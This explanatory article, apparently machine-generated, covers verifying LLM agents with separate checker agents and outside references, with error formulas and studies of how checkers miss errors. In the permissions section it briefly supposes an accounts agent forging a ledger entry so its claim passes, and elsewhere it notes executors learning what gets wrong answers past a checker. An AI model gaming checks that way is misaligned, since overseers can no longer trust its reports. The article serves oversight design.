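# Pairing an acting AI agent with a fact-checking agent and outside reference sources

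## The acting agent, the checking agent and the outside reference

A language-model agent is a text-producing model that runs inside a loop of ordinary software. The software gives the model a task, carries out the tool calls the model writes (such as a search, a database query or a payment), feeds the results back, and repeats until the model stops. Agents can therefore change records as well as write text, and a mistake in one step can spread to later steps.

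One common remedy is to pair the acting agent, called the executor, with a checker. The executor does the task by writing the answer, calling the tools and changing the records. The checker is a separate agent or program that judges the executor's claims and actions. Many such pipelines also have a reference, a source outside both agents that the checker can test claims against, such as a contract archive or a payments ledger.

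An executor leaves two kinds of evidence. The state is the records as the executor left them, and the trace is the log of what it did and saw. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight but has succeeded only if the airline's database holds a reservation. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a budgeting assistant that reports "Done" after 51 logged events. The state is enough to show that the user's savings goal is $20,000, but only the trace shows whether the assistant looked at the bank account before it reported a total. A checker has to compare the two to find one of the errors, because the saved report put Amazon spending at $1,147 while the account data the assistant had retrieved gave $1,832.48.

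A trace can show that a lookup happened and what it returned, but not that the result was true.

### Three claims and three kinds of reference

An accounts agent at a small firm might answer a colleague's question about a supplier with three sentences, each of which needs a different kind of reference.

- "Invoice 4471 was paid on 3 March for $1,250." This calls for an authoritative record, a database or an API (a programmatic interface to another system) that the firm treats as the place where the fact lives. The checker sends a query and compares the value that comes back with the value in the claim.
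- "The contract allows returns within 30 days." This calls for a document collection, a body of texts that the checker searches for passages bearing on the claim. What the search can establish is support: a source says what the claim says, which does not make the claim true.
- "The attached PDF is the signed version." This calls for a provenance validator, a program that examines the recorded origin and history of a piece of data, for instance a digital signature or an edit log. It can show that a file is the one that somebody signed, and it has nothing to offer on whether the contents are accurate.

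### One output through the pipeline

The executor acts first. It reads the colleague's question, runs its searches and drafts the three sentences. The harness (the software around the model) logs each step.

Next, a model or a program splits the draft into claims small enough to check one at a time. The invoice sentence contains three: that somebody paid, when they paid and how much. In *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026), a system that explores document collections and writes up what it finds, the checker splits the claims itself and gives each sub-claim a yes or no. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) divides the work among six model roles, separates claim extraction from evidence review, and uses fixed software to route work between the roles. One drawback of checking claim by claim is that the checker sees only what the executor wrote. If the reply should have mentioned a second, disputed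 invoice but didn't, there is no claim to check.

Each claim is then checked against a reference that might settle it. Sanayei and colleagues describe this step with unusual precision. An investigating model inside their verifier produces claims about a finished run, each with a type and a locator, the address where the evidence should be. Software fetches the content from that address, so the check doesn't rely on the investigating model's summary. Exact values are compared mechanically, so a claim that a lookup returned $200 fails if the log shows $250. Claims that need reading go to a separate model call, which is given only the claim and the cited passage. If nothing is found at the address, the claim fails immediately. Claims that pass go into a receipt, a record of the evidence that anyone can later compare with the verdict.

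The checker marks each claim as verified, rejected or unresolved. For example, it verifies a claim about a payment if the ledger shows that $1,250 was paid on 3 March, as the acting agent said. It rejects a claim about returns if the contract contradicts it with a clause allowing returns within 14 days. It leaves a claim about a PDF's signature unresolved if the file has no signature data. A reference's coverage is the share of claims it can confirm or contradict. Coverage depends on the question, so even a complete and accurate ledger covers none of the claims about returns.

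Designers disagree about how to treat unresolved claims. *VeriCUA* (2026), a verifier for agents that operate a computer through its screen, may abstain when the evidence is too thin. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed clearing protocol for commerce between agents, allows abstention and adds a verdict for disputed cases. The instructions in *Veritas* (2026), a tool that writes verifiers for agent tasks, tell the verifier's author to skip requirements that the verifier cannot check from the available evidence. Jia and colleagues are stricter and score a sub-claim 0 if the checker runs out of turns, and Sanayei and colleagues likewise count an undecided criterion as unmet. These choices affect the error figures, because counting unresolved claims as failures blocks some correct work and accepting them releases some wrong work.

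The last component is the gate, the software that uses the verdict to release an output or action, block it, or send the work back. In *Nomad* the gate is a score threshold. The checker averages its yes-or-no marks, and if the average is too low, its comments go back to the executor for another attempt. If the work still falls short after a fixed number of rounds, the system publishes nothing. Averaging the marks seems risky to me.

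If two of the accounts agent's three sentences pass the check, the average score is 0.67, and any threshold below that lets the wrong return period through with the rest. Requiring every claim to pass avoids this but delays more correct work.

To prevent a wrong payment, the gate also has to sit between the executor's decision and the tool call. A verifier that starts after the run has ended, as in *VeriCUA*, can only report the payment.

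### Four ways in which the agents can differ

"A second agent" can refer to several designs. The acting agent and the checking agent can differ in their roles, the information they see, their tools and their permissions, and real systems combine these differences freely.

Role is the easiest difference to set up between the two agents, because one model can fill both roles under two prompts. The executor has to produce a finished answer, while the checker only has to judge it.

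Designers usually give the two agents different information by isolating the checker, which means withholding the executor's answer or reasoning so that the checker does not repeat the same error. Jia and colleagues pass on only the final statement, without its citations or the reasoning and tool calls behind it. The drawback is that an isolated checker cannot notice if the accounts agent copied the $1,250 from an email and never opened the ledger. Sanayei and colleagues get around this by dividing the checking work, so that the investigator reads the trace while the model call that judges a passage stays isolated.

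The checker's tools determine which evidence it can look up, whether that is the answer alone, the final state, the trace or an outside source. The two agents in *Nomad* have the same search and database tools, so the checker can search the same sources again but can't consult others. In *Multi-LLM Agents Architecture for Claim Verification*, Fenza, Furno and colleagues (2025) gave no tools to the agents that deliver the final verdict, to see how much each evidence-gathering agent contributed.

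The accounts agent may have permission to post payments, but its checker needs only permission to read. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for agents, shows one strict arrangement. The software logs the agent's claim that it has finished but never reads that field when deciding whether to stop, and the agent cannot edit the checker. The agent should not be able to edit the reference either. An accounts agent with write access to the ledger could enter a payment for invoice 4471 and make its claim pass without any money moving.

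### Counting the errors

Suppose an executor produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a checker sorts them as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Checker rejects | Checker accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right outputs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of rejected outputs that were wrong, 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the same as the detection rate when "wrong" is the positive class. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.71. The residual error is the share of accepted outputs that are still wrong, and these are the errors that reach the pipeline's users. Here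 it is 20 of 875, or about 2.3%, down from 10% without the checker.

Precision and F1 depend on how common errors are, so scores from a test set do not carry over to a workplace with a different error rate. In *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of 64 articles on fact-checking with language models, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) warn that the standard measures can mislead when one label is much rarer than the other. On a test with equal numbers of faulty and clean runs, Sanayei and colleagues report a detection rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so nearly every alarm was correct. If only 1 run in 100 were faulty, the same rates would produce about two false alarms for every correct one.

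Accuracy figures can also leave out unresolved cases. Fenza and colleagues tested on FEVER, a collection of claims based on Wikipedia and labelled "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info". They used only claims with the first two labels and left inconclusive answers out of the score, so their best accuracy, 85%, covers only the claims on which the system reached a verdict.

### Where the design comes from

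Accountants had the main ideas long before computers. *Evolution of Western Internal Control Theory* traces the internal check to the treasury of ancient Egypt and describes its main characteristic as the separation of duties, meaning that no person or department should hold full authority alone. Banks apply the rule when one employee enters a transaction and another authorises it. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) brought this kind of commercial practice into computer security because, they argued, a business worries more about the integrity of its data than about disclosure. The 2025 revision of *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's rules for federal managers, still has a section on the segregation of duties.

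Accounting has another control, reconciliation, in which somebody compares the firm's own balance with the bank statement. The bank statement is a record that the firm did not write, whereas the second person added by separation of duties may be reading the same papers as the first.

Two methods from 2023 each applied one of these ideas to language models. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), a single model drafts an answer, writes questions to test the draft, answers them and revises. If the draft gives dates for the Mexican–American War, a test question asks when the war started and ended. In the "factored" version, the model answers each question in a fresh prompt that leaves out the draft, since models tend to repeat mistakes that appear in their prompts. This isolates the checking step but gives it no outside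 reference. The researchers mentioned search engines as a possible addition but chose not to explore them. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that without external data, the model may confirm its own wrong answer.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) took roughly the opposite approach a few months earlier. A model drafts an answer, tests it with a search engine or a code interpreter, writes a critique and corrects the draft, and it can repeat this cycle several times. The same model writes the draft and the critique, with the whole draft in its context, so the check is not isolated. The method does add outside evidence, and on question answering most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the search tool.

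Later pipelines often combine the two ideas and add claim splitting, receipts and a gate. A good result for the whole pipeline is then not enough to identify which parts made it reliable. Here, a part contributes to reliability if removing, replacing or corrupting it would change the error rate.

The accounts agent could be tested in four ways. The first is to remove the checker and have the executor query the ledger itself before it replies. The second is to replace the checker with a stronger model or with a short script that compares amounts. The third is to keep both agents and take away the ledger. The fourth is to corrupt only the ledger, so that it shows $1,250 for invoice 4471 when the bank sent $1,520. The executor and the checker would then make a shared error, a mistake both make because they rely on the same source, and the gate would release the reply with a valid receipt attached.

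## Theory: what a second agent can add and what only a reference can add

How much a checker helps depends on three numbers: the executor's error rate e, the checker's detection rate d and its false-alarm rate f. Out of all outputs, a share e(1−d) is wrong and gets through, and a share (1−e)(1−f) is right and gets through. The residual error follows from these two shares:

residual error = e(1−d) / [e(1−d) + (1−e)(1−f)]

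Suppose an executor is wrong 10% of the time and a checker rejects 5% of correct outputs. If the checker catches half of the errors, 5% of all outputs are wrong and accepted and 85.5% are right and accepted, so the residual error (the share of accepted outputs that are wrong) is 5.5%. If it catches 95% of the errors, only 0.5% of all outputs are wrong and accepted, and the residual error falls to 0.6%.

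False alarms affect this figure much less. Raising f from 5% to 20% in the second case increases the residual error only from 0.6% to 0.7%, although the pipeline now blocks a fifth of its correct work. The gap between d and f matters more. When the two are equal, the formula reduces to e, so the checker does not lower the error rate. For example, a coin toss would catch 50% of errors but also reject 50% of correct outputs, leaving the error rate at 10%.

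The formula treats e and d as independent, but changing the executor can change both. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed programs that 17 models had written for HumanEval, a set of coding exercises with short test suites. The share of wrong programs that passed the tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. The same tests therefore had a detection rate of 98.5% for Vicuna-7B and 69% for GPT-4o. Because the detection rate depends on both the executor and the checker, anyone who upgrades the executor has to measure it again.

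### Retrying until the checker accepts

Many pipelines send rejected work back for another attempt. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to be wrong, then in each round the checker accepts a wrong output with probability w = e(1−d), accepts a correct one with probability a = (1−e)(1−f), and otherwise rejects the output, which starts a new round. Whichever round the accepted output comes from, the chance that it is wrong is w/(a+w), the same residual error as before.

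Iyengar gives the exact chance that a pipeline with up to N attempts delivers a correct answer:

chance of a correct answer = a/(a+w) × [1 − (1−a−w)^N]

With e = 0.10, d = 0.80 and f = 0.05, one attempt delivers a correct answer 85.5% of the time, two attempts 96.2% and three attempts 97.5%. More attempts can raise this to at most 97.7%, because retrying replaces outputs the checker rejected but doesn't correct the wrong ones it accepted.

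Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew the same conclusion about imperfect verifiers in general, that no computing budget lifts accuracy past that ceiling. Their results on HumanEval were worse than the formula predicts, because tasks differ in difficulty and the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy, with an error rate of 5%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 55%. The average error rate is still 10%, and the residual error after one attempt is still 2.3%. If the pipeline retries every task until an answer passes, the residual error rises to 3.0%. The increase occurs because many hard tasks are rejected in the first round, and about a fifth of the answers that eventually pass on hard tasks are wrong.

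Retrying can therefore do harm when a wrong answer has serious consequences. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, where the gap between automatic and manual marking persisted as the number of samples grew.

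Independence fails when the executor gets the checker's comments back along with the rejected draft. A useful comment lowers e on the next attempt, but it also gives the executor information about what the checker looks for, which might help a wrong answer pass. Which effect is larger can't be determined from the formula.

### More checkers, and the errors they share

A second checker might lower the residual error even if retrying cannot. Suppose it also detects 80% of errors, and the gate blocks an output when either checker rejects it. If the two checkers miss errors independently, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. The residual error then falls from 2.3% to 0.5%, but the false-alarm rate rises to nearly 10%. If they miss the same errors, the residual error stays at 2.3%.

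Software engineers tried this idea decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate programmers write the same program from one specification and the system compares the outputs as it runs. Swedish State Railways used two such programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the programs' outputs differed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that people are experimenting with many versions again because models can write code cheaply.

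Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

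Twenty-three versions succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two cases, eight versions failed. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is wrong in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one had checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero but forgotten to test for 180 degrees. The joint failures involved versions from both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain them. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody.

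Knight and Leveson's result concerned one application. It meant that N-version systems may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they never work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they repeated that they had tested only the hypothesis that failures are statistically independent.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much correlated observations are worth. If n observations have an average pairwise correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

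effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

The effective number of observations is n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. For any ρ above zero, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many observations there are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language-model judges that classified the same items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

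In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured the correlation between one checker's mistakes on eight answers to the same prompt, not between the mistakes of eight different checkers. Xin drew eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to each of 24,998 mathematics prompts, and scored them with rule-based programs that compare an answer with the known solution. Such programs make mistakes, for example when a correct answer has an unfamiliar format. The correlation was ρ = 0.53, so eight judgements count as only 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may reflect that some prompts are harder than others, which Xin did not separate out. The finding is more relevant to retries than to panels of checkers, because a checker that misjudged the first attempt at a question will probably misjudge the next one too, and adding checkers does not address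 that.

Extra checkers still help in some settings. Iyengar compared one judge's verdict with the majority verdict from nine calls to judges drawn at random from a pool of eight. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the majority accepted slightly more right answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%), and the rate of correct final answers hardly changed. A third of all the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and improved final results by up to 4.8 percentage points. Majority voting amplifies the view most judges already hold, so whether it helps or hurts depends on whether most of them would catch the error.

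*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) derives a floor on the error rate for a family of critics that share a blind spot. Adding more critics from that family cannot bring the error rate below the share of errors that fall inside the blind spot. Suppose no available checker can see 15% of the executor's errors. Detection then cannot exceed 85%, and with e = 0.10 and f = 0.05 the residual error cannot fall below 1.7%. Reducing it further requires a new source of evidence or a checker with independent training.

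### The limit that evidence sets

Even a single checker of unlimited intelligence is limited by the information it receives. Suppose the accounts agent has no ledger and takes an invoice figure of $1,250 from an email. In one case the bank really sent $1,250, and in another it sent $1,520 and the email is wrong. The email is the same in both cases, so the executor's answer and everything else the checker receives are also the same. The checker must therefore reject the answer equally often in both. A rejection is a false alarm in the first case and a detection in the second, so d equals f for this kind of error and the residual error equals e. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a paper on agents with long-term memory, proves the same point in a lemma, which states that a verifier gives the same score to two candidate records that look identical to it.

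The general statement is the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let X be the fact in question, Z the evidence and V the verdict. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X, on average. If the checker works out V from Z alone, then

I(X;V) ≤ I(X;Z)

However much the evidence is processed, the verdict can't contain information about X that the evidence lacked. *Odds Law* (2026) applies this to verifiers in series. If they all work from the same evidence, the series can't decide more reliably than the best single decision from that evidence. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies it to several rounds of reasoning by language models. When the models receive the evidence once and then work only from each other's outputs, information about the evidence can be lost from round to round but not regained. To avoid this, each verification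 step has to go back to the evidence.

Most real cases lie between a perfect clue and no clue. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a bound for these, in a setting where an agent has to decide whether a change to itself has made it worse. In the notation used here, the bound is

d − f ≤ TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that any observable sign appears in wrong cases and in right ones. Suppose the most telling sign in the emails, perhaps an odd sender address, turns up 30 percentage points more often when the amount is wrong. A checker that keeps false alarms at 5% can then detect at most 35% of the wrong amounts, and with e = 0.10 the residual error is at least 7.1%. A ledger raises TV, and a cleverer reader of the same emails does not.

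*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes two ways a text-only judge can run into this limit. The verdict may depend on the state of an outside system that the text doesn't show, or on a fact the judge didn't learn in training, such as whether a dosage matches current prescribing information.

### What a checker can add without new evidence

The inequality limits what the evidence can support, but a checker without a reference can still catch cases where the executor used that evidence badly. The budgeting assistant that misreported the Amazon spending had already retrieved the right figure, so a checker needed only the trace to catch the error. A second calculation from the same numbers can also expose faulty arithmetic. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* lists errors of syntax and conflicts with cited evidence among the mistakes that are easy to detect.

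A checker also has knowledge from its training, which belongs in Z along with the text it is given. If the checker is a different model from the executor, it may have learned from a document that was not in the executor's training data, and the inequality then allows a gain. A copy of the executor has the same knowledge, so it lacks this advantage. Neither kind of checker will have learned about last week's payments from a private account, because no model's training data contain them.

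An isolated checker may also be less biased, because it is not checking its own draft. The theory allows for this benefit, but experiments are needed to measure how often models accept their own errors.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives some idea of how many errors a checker can catch by judging plausibility alone. Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures in financial summaries and asked models to flag suspicious claims without access to the company filings. Detection ranged from 51% for Llama-3-70B to 87% for Qwen3.5-397B. The models caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, because a wrong percentage often looks absurd while a wrong cost figure for a large company still looks plausible. These rates probably overstate what a checker would catch in practice, since the altered dollar amounts were off by 15% to 40% and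 an executor that confuses two adjacent quarters may be off by much less.

### Splitting the detection rate into parts

When a checker does have a reference, its detection rate depends on both. A simple way to separate them is

d = c·r·m + (1−c)·d₀

Here c is coverage, the share of errors about which the reference contains information. The reference is correct in a share r of those cases, and when it is correct, the checker interprets it correctly in a share m. The checker detects a share d₀ of the remaining errors using its own resources. The table shows some cases with illustrative inputs, and its last column assumes e = 0.10 and f = 0.05.

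| Case | c | r | m | d₀ | d | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 2.1% |
| Wider coverage | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.9% |
| Perfect reading | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 1.8% |
| Poor reading | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 5.2% |
| Poor reading, wider coverage | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 4.8% |
| Narrow coverage | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 6.2% |

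At the starting point, a checker that read perfectly would add only two points of detection, while a reference that covered 95% of errors would add ten. The difference comes more from how much room each has to improve than from the importance of references in general. The checker already reads correctly 97% of the time, whereas the reference leaves a fifth of the errors uncovered.

With m = 0.60, the order reverses. The checker misreads four in ten of the passages or records it consults, and detection drops to 0.53. Extending the reference to cover 95% of errors recovers four points, while restoring m to 0.97 recovers 29, so a team in this position would gain more from improving the checker's reading than from buying a bigger database. In the narrow-coverage case, most of the detection comes from d₀, so the natural improvement is a checker with better knowledge of its own. Raising d₀ from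 0.30 to 0.60 increases d from 0.43 to 0.67.

Real systems will break the formula's assumptions to some degree. The formula takes c as the coverage of wrong claims, which may be lower than the coverage of claims in general, since executors presumably make more mistakes about obscure matters, which references cover less well. It counts every case with a faulty reference as a miss, although a reference that is wrong in a different way from the executor would still produce a mismatch. It assumes that the error gets through whenever the checker misreads the reference. It also holds f constant, although a faulty or misread reference also causes the checker to reject correct work.

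### Why agreement means little when both agents read the same faulty source

The value of r is the reference's accuracy in the cases where the executor is wrong, not its accuracy overall. If the executor took its answer from a ledger that is also the reference, those cases are a skewed sample of the ledger's entries, so r can't be assumed to be 0.98 even if 98% of the entries are right.

Suppose the ledger is wrong in 2% of entries and the executor misreads 3% of what it looks up. About 4.9% of its answers will be wrong. In roughly three fifths of these, the entry is correct but the executor misread it, so a checker that opens the ledger can find the error. In the other two fifths, the executor copied a wrong entry, and the checker will find that the answer matches the ledger. So r is about 0.60 among the wrong answers. Changing r to that value in the table's starting case lowers d from 0.82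 to 0.53, about as much as poor reading did.

When two careful agents read the same ledger entry and agree, it is less likely that either misread it. But they would agree just as often if the entry were wrong, so the chance of a wrong entry stays at 2% however many agents agree. To lower that chance, the checker has to consult a record that was produced separately, such as the bank's statement. Experiments with corrupted sources can measure how strongly agents follow a false reference.

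### Errors that pass along a chain

So far the checker has judged each claim as the executor first made it. In longer pipelines, other agents rework the claim before anybody checks it. Singh and Pawar built a chain of four agents: a researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer produces a narrative, and a reviewer edits it for consistency without seeing the filings. In their example, an incorrect cost figure ($71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion) becomes "an 8.3% increase", then part of a paragraph about supply-chain pressure, and finally part of an approved report.

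They model this as a Markov process, a sequence in which the chance of the next step depends only on the current state. The states are raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. At each of the three handoffs, an error escapes detection with some probability s, and its chance of escaping all three is the product of the three probabilities.

To estimate these probabilities, the researchers inserted their 346 wrong figures after the first agent and, at each handoff, ran a program that checked numbers against the benchmark's known answers. The escape rates were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying them gives a predicted survival rate of 10.6% for the errors. The measured rate was 16.2%, compared with 60.7% without any checks.

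Multiplying the rates assumes that an error the first gate missed is as easy to catch at the second as any other error. The prediction looks fairly close, but this assumption appears to be wrong. Independent gates with these rates would together have caught 89% of the errors. The three gates caught 76.9%, barely more than the 75.4% that the first gate caught alone, because the later gates mostly flagged errors that the first had already flagged. This is the problem of shared error again, here with one program at three positions.

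Singh and Pawar also ran the same program only once, after the last agent, and 58.4% of the errors survived. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the two arrangements differed in more than timing. The gates between agents passed corrections on to the next agent, while the final check had no agent after it to make corrections and did not block the report. A final check that withheld flagged reports might have done much better.

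The decline in detectability has firmer support, because it was measured with the same instruments at all four stages. GPT-4o without a reference flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the reviewer's. For the program with access to the true figures, the rate fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. In the detection formula, c shrinks along the chain. A reference can be used to check a cost figure, but not a vague phrase like "significant cost headwinds".

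Early checking also had a drawback. In about a third of the cases that the gates caught, the report no longer contained the wrong figure but didn't contain the right one either.

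## Experiments that separate the roles but add no new evidence

Researchers have kept the evidence fixed, varied either who checks or how much of the executor's work the checker sees, and measured how many errors the checker catches.

### One model reviewing its own answer

The simplest design uses a single model, which answers a question and then reviews and revises its answer when prompted. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that, without outside feedback, this often failed to improve answers on reasoning tasks. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, found no earlier work that showed successful correction on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model. It did find that correction worked well on tasks with reliable external feedback.

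In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) ran the test on newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and found that the result depended on the task. In SAT problems, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding these values is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. A second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average and raised Haiku's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, Haiku's second pass changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly.

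This pattern fits the theory, because a SAT formula contains everything needed to judge an answer, so a second look can use evidence that the first one failed to use. The gains were also larger on BBEH subtasks where answers were easier to check. But a second pass also gives the model more computing time, and Stav and colleagues did not compare it with other uses of that time, such as drawing several answers and taking the most common one. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, also reports gains from self-review, with steadier results when the method uses outside resources.

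Part of the difficulty seems to come from where the error appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle the same error in their own output and in outside text. Its "blind spot", a measure of how much worse they do on their own output, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and was still 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models wrote words such as "but" and "however" far more often in response to outside errors, and forcing such a word into their own output made them correct themselves more often, so they evidently had the knowledge to find many of these errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that models can recover from mistakes inserted into their reasoning, so the blind spot is far from total.

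If the location of the error matters, just pasting the answer into a new session might help. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this as an easy way to separate the roles, but it does not measure the blind spot directly.

### Six models checking one another's errors

A fresh context did not remove the problem in a large test on medical images. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models that can read images. Each model answered questions from five datasets and then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted more than 70% of their wrong answers.

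A model that accepts most of its own errors may favor its own answers, or it may accept most errors regardless of who made them. To separate these possibilities, the researchers collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them without being told which model wrote each one, which gave 122,364 verdicts. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much more likely a checker is to accept a wrong answer because it wrote the answer itself. The statistical model accounted for some checkers being more lenient and some executors making more convincing mistakes.

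All six models showed this effect, with odds ratios from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a checker accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, its odds of accepting one are 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 would raise the odds for its own wrong answers to about 3.5, so it would accept about 78% of them. With a ratio of 8.53, it would accept about 93%.

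These ratios describe only wrong answers, so they can overstate how much better a different model is at checking. Jin and colleagues ran a second experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. Having another of these models do the check would therefore raise both the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f, but widen the gap between them by only 7.1 points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). The gain was 26 points for Gemma-4 but close to zero or negative for three of the six models.

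### Why a stronger executor's mistakes are harder to catch

The benefit of a second model also depends on how good the executor is. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of 15 models check solutions written by all 15 to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The checkers had no answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

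Stronger models tend to fail on harder problems, which could explain the drop by itself. Zhou and colleagues ruled this out by using only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong solution. The same developer makes both Qwen models, so leniency towards a related model might also contribute, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern in all three subjects.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the different kinds of mistakes that weak and strong models make. A weak model's wrong solution often contradicts itself or contains some other visible slip, so a checker can reject it by reading carefully. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason correctly from there. A checker that compares neighbouring steps finds nothing wrong, because each later step follows from the one before. When a separate model looked for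 surface errors in the solutions, it found fewer as the executors became stronger.

To catch an overlooked case, the checker has to work on the problem itself. Checkers often wrote their own solution and compared it with the executor's. On hard problems, their solutions were often wrong, and 39.1% of the false alarms involved such a mistake. A checker's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve problems when the problems were of medium difficulty, but very little when they were hard.

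Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the checker made little difference when the executor was strong, but helped more when it was weak. On a group of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B without a checker and 2.5 points behind when GPT-4o filtered the answers of both. Most of these models are well behind current ones, but the trend also held for reasoning models and for the larger Qwen3-235B. Iyengar found a similar pattern using tests instead of a language model as the checker: the tests caught fewer of GPT-4o's errors than of a weak model's.

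### Hiding the executor's answer

Jin and colleagues also tested the simplest form of isolation, in which the model answers the question again without seeing the first answer and then compares the two. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases. In a separate scoring, only about 8% of the new answers were right. The model still has to solve much the same visual problem when the first answer is hidden, so it can make the same mistake again.

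They then compared several procedures on the same answers. The last two columns of the table below are approximate because they are calculated from published averages and the residual-error formula. The starting error rate of 59% is also an average.

| Procedure | Wrong answers rejected (d) | Right answers rejected (f) | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | – | 59% |
| Judge the answer directly | 27% | 16% | 55% |
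| Answer again without seeing it, then compare | 10% | 5% | 57% |
| Describe the image first, then judge the answer | 41% | 26% | 53% |
| MirageCheck | 60% | 38% | 48% |

Answering again from scratch was less effective than judging the answer directly. The most effective procedure was Jin and colleagues' own, MirageCheck, which rechecks only answers that the model has accepted. The model first produces a rival answer without access to the original, and a second call turns the difference between the two into a neutral question about the image. If one answer places an abnormality in the left lung and the other in the right, the question might be which side looks abnormal. A third call answers this question from the image, without access to either answer. A fourth decides which answer the observation supports, without being told which was the original.

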